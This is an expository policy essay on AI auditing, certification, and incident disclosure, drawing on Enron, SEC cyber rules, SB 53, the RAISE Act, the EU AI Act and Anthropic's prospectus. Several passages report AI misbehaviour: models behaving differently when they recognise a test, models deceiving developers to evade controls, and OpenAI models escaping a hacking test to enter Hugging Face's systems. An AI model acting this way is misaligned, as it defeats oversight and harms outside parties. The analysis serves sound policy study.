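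In the United States, a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), sets accounting standards, but its rules count because the SEC recognizes them under Sarbanes-Oxley. The SEC must first find that the board meets certain criteria, including the ability to keep its standards current, according to *financial assurance*, published by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Sarbanes-Oxley also required public companies to pay FASB a fee, so it no longer had to depend on donations.

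In 2001, the foundation behind the International Accounting Standards Board asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the people in charge, according to an email from Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit. An AI standards board that relied on donations from three or four developers could expect the same question from its donors.

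Companies can also exploit a written standard. US rules then let a company keep a partnership like Enron's off its books if outsiders had put up at least 3% of the money. Enron designed its partnerships around that threshold, and in November 2001 it had to correct years of accounts, partly because one partnership had not met it. If a rule let developers release any model that scored below 20% on a particular hacking test, they would have a similar incentive to design their models around the test. The board would need to revise its tests often, and auditors would need permission to report when a company had met the standard in a misleading way. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) adds that audit rules written country by country are likely to overlap, which is an argument for one international board.

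In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that several private bodies compete to certify AI developers. The government would authorize and oversee these bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. The body would check whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care. If it does, people couldn't sue the developer for harm that users cause by misusing its models. For example, if a criminal used a chatbot to write a convincing scam and the victims sued, a certified developer would be protected, while one that had not joined would face the ordinary law. The protection would not extend to claims under civil rights or consumer protection laws.

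This gives developers a strong reason to take part without forcing them to, and it allows experiments while nobody knows which standards work. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. But developers would also have a reason to join whichever body was easiest to satisfy. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third rating agency, Fitch, won more business from Moody's and S&P, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

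Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. The most useful would probably be to have the government test a few models certified by each body and publish the results, so that a lenient body would stand out. Victims would also have more at stake than in an ordinary audit, because investors can still sue a company whose auditor was careless, while a careless certificate under Ball's plan could leave people with nobody to sue for the misuse.

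The table compares these plans with an ordinary financial audit. "Probably" marks an inference from how similar arrangements work.

| | Who chooses and pays | What the standard is | What the auditor sees | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit since 2002 | Independent directors choose; the company pays | Accounting rules from FASB | The company's books and controls | The PCAOB |
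| SB 315 | The developer | The act and the developer's own framework | Everything reasonably necessary, often on the premises | No dedicated body |
| Long-Term Stock Exchange | Probably the listed company | The company's AI risk policies and the exchange's rules | Probably what the rules and the company allow | Probably the exchange, which the SEC oversees |
| Gadinis | Probably the developer | Requirements from an independent board | Probably whatever the board requires | Would need a body like the PCAOB |
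| Ball | The developer chooses a body and probably pays it | Each body's own | Each body decides | The government, which authorizes the bodies |

### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet its partners still didn't want to lose it. An AI auditor could depend far more on each client. If three specialist firms divided six developers equally, each client would provide about half of a firm's audit income. Banning auditors from consulting for their clients would help, but Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to protect.

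On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for this, and thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

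Accenture has another business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help businesses use Anthropic's Claude models, and Accenture said it would train about 30,000 staff on them. Accenture would therefore lose sales if its evaluators damaged Claude's reputation. This is close to the conflict of interest that Sarbanes-Oxley tried to prevent, although the evaluators work for a separate part of Accenture and no law requires Anthropic to hire evaluators.

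Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. It also says evaluators need independence, which includes owning no shares in the company. METR will publish its findings, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access and for how long. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether the approach will produce meaningful oversight.

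An experiment in India suggests that the way auditors are chosen and paid can greatly affect how truthfully they report. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent someone to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

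Illinois could try the same under SB 315, which already makes large developers pay fees. The state could add the cost of the audit to those fees and choose the auditor from an approved list. If there were ten developers and each audit cost $5 million, the total would be $50 million a year. Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder than funding them. AI audits are also more difficult to check than the audits in the Gujarat experiment, because anyone with the right equipment can repeat a measurement of smoke from a chimney.

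Some groups doubt that private auditors should have the main role. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier labs, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. Under ARI's (2026) plan for government examinations, accredited private firms might later add to the examiners' work, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

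### Auditing a process and certifying a model

KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on February 24, 2023, two weeks before the bank failed, and many people asked how the auditor could have missed the danger. An audit opinion covers whether the accounts fairly present a bank's finances under the accounting rules, not whether the bank is sound. The accounts did disclose that the bank's bonds had lost a great deal of value, so KPMG could have done its job properly even though the bank collapsed.

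An audit under SB 315 is limited in a similar way. Suppose a developer's framework says that, before any release, it will test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, have two outside experts review the results and get a senior manager's approval. An auditor can check all of this by finding the test records for each release, interviewing the experts and comparing the date of approval with the date of release. It can also ask an engineer to try releasing a model in a test system without the approval, to see whether the software blocks it. Since a developer releases only a few major models a year, the auditor could check every release instead of a sample.

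The auditor could then truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework and that the controls worked. The model might still be dangerous because the test left out an important technique, or because the model behaved differently when it recognized a test. Gadinis (2026) notes that Anthropic warns investors of the second problem in its share prospectus. Neither an auditor nor a chief executive could certify that the model is safe, because no method can establish how it will behave in untested situations.

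The question of whether the framework itself is any good falls between these two. An auditor can reasonably comment on it, for example by saying that the biological test is easier than the one other developers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes this kind of judgment in its definition of an audit, which covers both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the auditor stated the level, readers would know how thorough the audit had been.

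Under SB 315, the developer publishes the summary of the audit, and most people will read only the summary. A developer could use it to reassure customers about a new model, much as Madoff used his SEC examinations. The legislature could make this harder by requiring the auditor to write the summary and to state near the top the main dangers it did not test for.

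## Public-company disclosure and the reporting of AI incidents

A company that sells shares to the public must publish more than its audited accounts. In the United States it files an annual report, Form 10-K, with its accounts, a description of its business and a list of its main risks. After each of the first three quarters it files a shorter report, Form 10-Q. If something important happens in between, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of the chief executive, the company usually has four business days to announce it on Form 8-K. Anyone can read these reports on the SEC's website.

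Much of what public companies must disclose depends on materiality, the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. The Supreme Court set the test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. Investors in a drug company that earns $1 billion a year would hardly care about a 50% chance that it loses a $4 million lawsuit, but they would care about a 10% chance that regulators withdraw its best-selling drug.

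A public company doesn't have to publish every material fact. It generally has to disclose one only if a form or rule requires it, or if leaving it out would make another statement misleading. If no form requires companies to report AI accidents, a company may be able to keep quiet about a serious one for some time.

### The rule on cyberattacks

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule is the closest thing in securities law to a duty to report AI incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* sets out the rule's terms. A public company must report a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. Companies must also explain in each annual report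 how they manage cyber risk.

The four business days run from the company's decision that the attack is material, which may come well after the attack itself. If a retailer finds an intruder on Monday, March 2, and concludes on Thursday, March 12, that the theft of customer data is material, its report is due on Wednesday, March 18. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in reaching the decision, but "unreasonable" is loose enough to give companies considerable discretion over how long they take.

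The US Attorney General can postpone a report, at first for up to 30 days, if publishing it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay, and the company reported the theft on July 12.

In the first months of the rule, some companies filed under Item 1.05 before they knew whether an incident was material, which made small incidents look serious. In May 2024 SEC staff asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary category. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05.

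A common complaint is that the reports are vague. Only one of 71 filings under Item 1.05 named the attacker, according to the data vendor edgar.tools, although 68% reported disruption to the business. A doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), found that the rule had made disclosure more timely, but that companies' first reports were shorter and less specific, though more likely to discuss materiality and to have a follow-up. It also found that share prices reacted more strongly to reports on Form 8-K than to other breach announcements, even after controlling for the severity of the incidents.

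Reports filed this quickly will be somewhat vague, because a company may not know much after four days and the rule lets it leave out technical details that would hinder its response. On the whole, investors seem better off with an early, thin report and a later update than with a full account months afterwards.

The SEC has brought few cases over cyber disclosures. In October 2024, four technology companies agreed to pay about $7 million in total for misleading investors about the effects of a hack that spread through SolarWinds software. One of them, Unisys, had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions into its own systems. The SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds itself in November 2025. Vaquill's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Update* concludes that the agency wins when a company's public statements contradict its internal records. If an AI developer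 had to keep records of its safety tests, a regulator could more easily catch public statements that contradicted those records.

The SEC does not appear to have proposed changing Item 1.05 in 2026, but it is reviewing its disclosure rules generally. One idea in BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* is to simplify the annual description of cyber policies to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices." People who want disclosure to make companies safer would see that pressure as an advantage.

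### Extending the rule to AI

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC handle AI disclosure as it handled the disclosure of cyberattacks. The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI events are material. It would then add an AI item to Form 8-K and a section to the annual report on who oversees the company's AI, how the company tests it and which outside suppliers it depends on.

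An effect on the business would trigger a report. A bank would not have to report an update to its lending model, but it would have to file if the new model mispriced enough loans to matter to investors. The proposal's other examples are a long outage and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. This approach would cover banks, insurers and hospital chains that use AI, which the laws on frontier developers do not.

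Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI, from November 2022 to September 2025, to show that companies currently say too little. They used a language model to classify the tone of the filings with enough text, and it marked 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most of the filings announced deals or results, and few mentioned safety. The filings show what companies like to talk about, but not how many accidents they left out.

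The proposal also covers private companies. Under a 2012 law, a company can have almost 2,000 shareholders of record before it must register with the SEC, up from 500, provided few of them are ordinary investors. An investment vehicle counts as one shareholder, so 4,000 investors spread across 40 vehicles count as 40 shareholders. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind each vehicle. They would also limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report, for example to $1 billion over its lifetime.

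On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee made a milder proposal that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its effects on their operations separately from its effects on consumers, according to Jia's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* These disclosures would fit into the existing rules. The committee can only advise, and Atkins and Peirce were sceptical. Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu* reports that Peirce warned against assuming that the SEC should regulate AI by default.

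Jia thinks the SEC should begin with guidance and move to rules later, as it did for cyberattacks. That was a sensible way to learn, but it took twelve years, from staff guidance in 2011 to the rule in 2023. AI developers are likely to change their systems substantially in that time.

### Reporting duties in AI law

Laws written specifically for AI focus on harm to the public. California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act sets separate incident-reporting duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems.

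| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC cyber rule | A cyber incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The public | Depends on the case |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
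| RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, models with systemic risk | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health or property | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
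| EU, high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | Set by national law |

The last row will matter little until the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. New York chose its Department of Financial Services to receive reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and has for years required them to report cyberattacks within 72 hours.

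SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is the theft of a model, or tampering with one, when this leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophe of the kind the law is meant to prevent. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company would therefore not have to report the theft of its best model as long as nobody had been hurt.

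SB 53 also requires something roughly like a quarterly report. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public sees neither these summaries nor the incident reports, but the state will publish an anonymized account of incidents each year from 2027.

### One break-in under each rule

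The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how these duties differ. OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and entered Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own.

**California.** Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The test was designed to measure hacking, and OpenAI did not mean it to provoke an escape. But breaking through a technical barrier isn't obviously deception, so unless the models also misled OpenAI, the company probably had no duty to report.

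New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Under its final definition, the answer would probably have been the same as in California, but with a shorter deadline. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 was broader and would have fitted the break-in much better. It covered a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of a developer's controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm.

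The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives signatories five days to submit a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. A report was probably due if any of the models was already on the European market, but OpenAI could argue that the duty to report had not begun if all of them were still in development. The separate reporting duty for high-risk systems would not have applied to a hacking test.

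OpenAI is a private company, so it did not have to inform investors by filing a Form 8-K with the SEC. A listed developer would have had to treat the intrusion into its own systems as a cyber incident, but report it only if it was material. Damage to Hugging Face would have counted only as far as it affected the developer's own business, for instance through a lawsuit.

OpenAI revealed the break-in anyway, but it is odd that AI agents could escape from a test and attack another company without clearly triggering a duty to report in the United States. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a report whenever an AI escapes its developer's controls and reaches outside systems, even if no one is hurt. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses so that they can learn from them before a crash happens.

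### Harm that investors can ignore

The materiality test protects investors, which limits what securities disclosure can do about AI. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion sees a 1% chance that its model will cause a disaster next year. The disaster would cost other people $20 billion, and lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company $1 billion. The company's expected loss is $10 million, or 0.002% of its value. Even if the disaster happened, shareholders would lose only 0.2%. Shareholders could reasonably ignore this risk, but the people facing an expected loss of $200 million would want to know about it.

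The gap gets wider for the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If a disaster did $500 billion of damage and courts made the developer pay for all of it, the company would be worthless, and a disaster ten times as bad would cost its shareholders nothing more.

Liability and damage to reputation can turn dangers to outsiders into dangers to the company. In May 2025 a US court let a mother's wrongful-death suit proceed against Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, which she blamed on a chatbot. A company facing many such suits would have a material risk to report.

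Materiality-based disclosure works best when a victim can trace the harm to a particular model and sue, and much less well when a criminal uses an open-weight model and nobody learns which one. It also depends on current liability law. Dean Ball's plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse would make some of those harms less costly to the companies, and so less likely to be material. A regulator would also want to hear about near misses, such as a model escaping without hurting anyone, but these may cost the developer almost nothing.

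### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file a prospectus as part of a registration statement, Form S-1. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, which described the company as one of three potential giant technology listings, along with SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The public version followed in October and let outsiders see how a frontier developer would describe the risk of catastrophe to investors.

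Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The website The State of AI had expected the filing to present such risks as matters of liability, reputation and regulation. It called a warning about human extinction "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

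The length of the risk disclosures is weak evidence of candor. A company has good reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a loss they were warned about. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus for people other than investors. This is a good idea, but the SEC would be the wrong agency to review that prospectus, because the reviewer would have to judge whether its claims about models were true.

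The prospectus is still useful to people who don't plan to invest, because it helps them judge how Anthropic would behave if safety required a long delay. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve later versions of itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A special share will also let the founders largely control the company for as long as they like.

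*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that a company should not disclose a risk of catastrophe and then sell shares before any public authority can evaluate the risk or stop deployment. Securities regulation does leave this gap. The SEC can delay an offering if the disclosures are inadequate, but it can't refuse one because the product is dangerous.

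Delaying public offerings would be a poor way to close that gap, though, because developers could go on training models while publishing less about themselves. They would not soon run out of money, either. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, though it had also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing. The better argument for waiting is that new shareholders may press a company to put growth ahead of safety. The founders' control makes that less likely at Anthropic, but it also makes the founders harder to overrule.

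### The SEC's plan to require less

The SEC is trying to shrink the disclosure system as AI companies prepare to join it. The January 2026 *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) says that the rules should draw out material information without compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. Several proposals have followed.

| Proposed in 2026 | What would change | What it could mean for a listed AI developer |
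|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Companies could report every six months instead of every quarter | Longer gaps between financial reports |
| May 19 | About 80% of public companies would qualify for lighter disclosure | No auditor's test of financial controls for at least the first five years |
| May 29 | The SEC would repeal its 2024 climate rules, which never took effect | No federal duty to publish emissions from data centers under those rules |
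| November | Pay disclosures would focus on the chief executive and finance chief | Less information on whether other leaders earn bonuses for launching models |

The SEC proposed the option of semiannual reporting mainly because companies have been avoiding the stock market. The number of listed companies fell from more than 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,000 in 2024. According to Paul Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026), the agency hopes that fewer reports will make companies more willing to go public and stay public. The SEC likewise says in its executive pay proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), that it wants to reduce the disclosure burden while keeping material information.

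Critics reply that companies stay private because raising money privately has become so easy. The $141 billion that Anthropic has raised privately is good evidence for this. Anthropic also decided to seek a listing under the existing rules, so the reporting burden can't have deterred it much.

Half-yearly reporting has drawn the most opposition. More than 200,000 people sent comments, and 99% of them opposed it, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the campaign site Keep It Quarterly. People who answer a campaign are not a representative sample of the public, but professional groups objected too. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two advisers' groups warned of wider information gaps and higher costs. Half-yearly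 reporting was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* reported criticism from a group of professors who thought the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

The SEC's proposal to let public companies report every six months instead of every three would be less radical than it sounds. The law firm Dorsey notes that US companies reported every six months from 1955 to 1970, and that about half of European public companies still report quarterly although EU law requires only half-yearly reports. Companies would also still have to file Form 8-K when something important happened, according to Particle.news' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. Strauss and colleagues suggest a trade in which companies report less often but have stronger duties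 to report events. That would suit AI, because even three months is too long to wait for news of a serious accident. So far the SEC has proposed less frequent reporting but not the stronger duties.

Foley's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) explains that the SEC's May 19 proposal would excuse companies in the lighter filer category from the auditor's test of internal controls that Congress introduced after Enron. Companies would leave that category only once their publicly held shares had been worth at least $2 billion for two years running and they had been reporting for at least 60 months, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*. Mondaq's description includes no exception to the 60-month condition for large companies, so an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could go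 five years without the test. The SEC could keep the relief for small companies and drop the waiting period for any company whose publicly held shares are worth more than, say, $10 billion.
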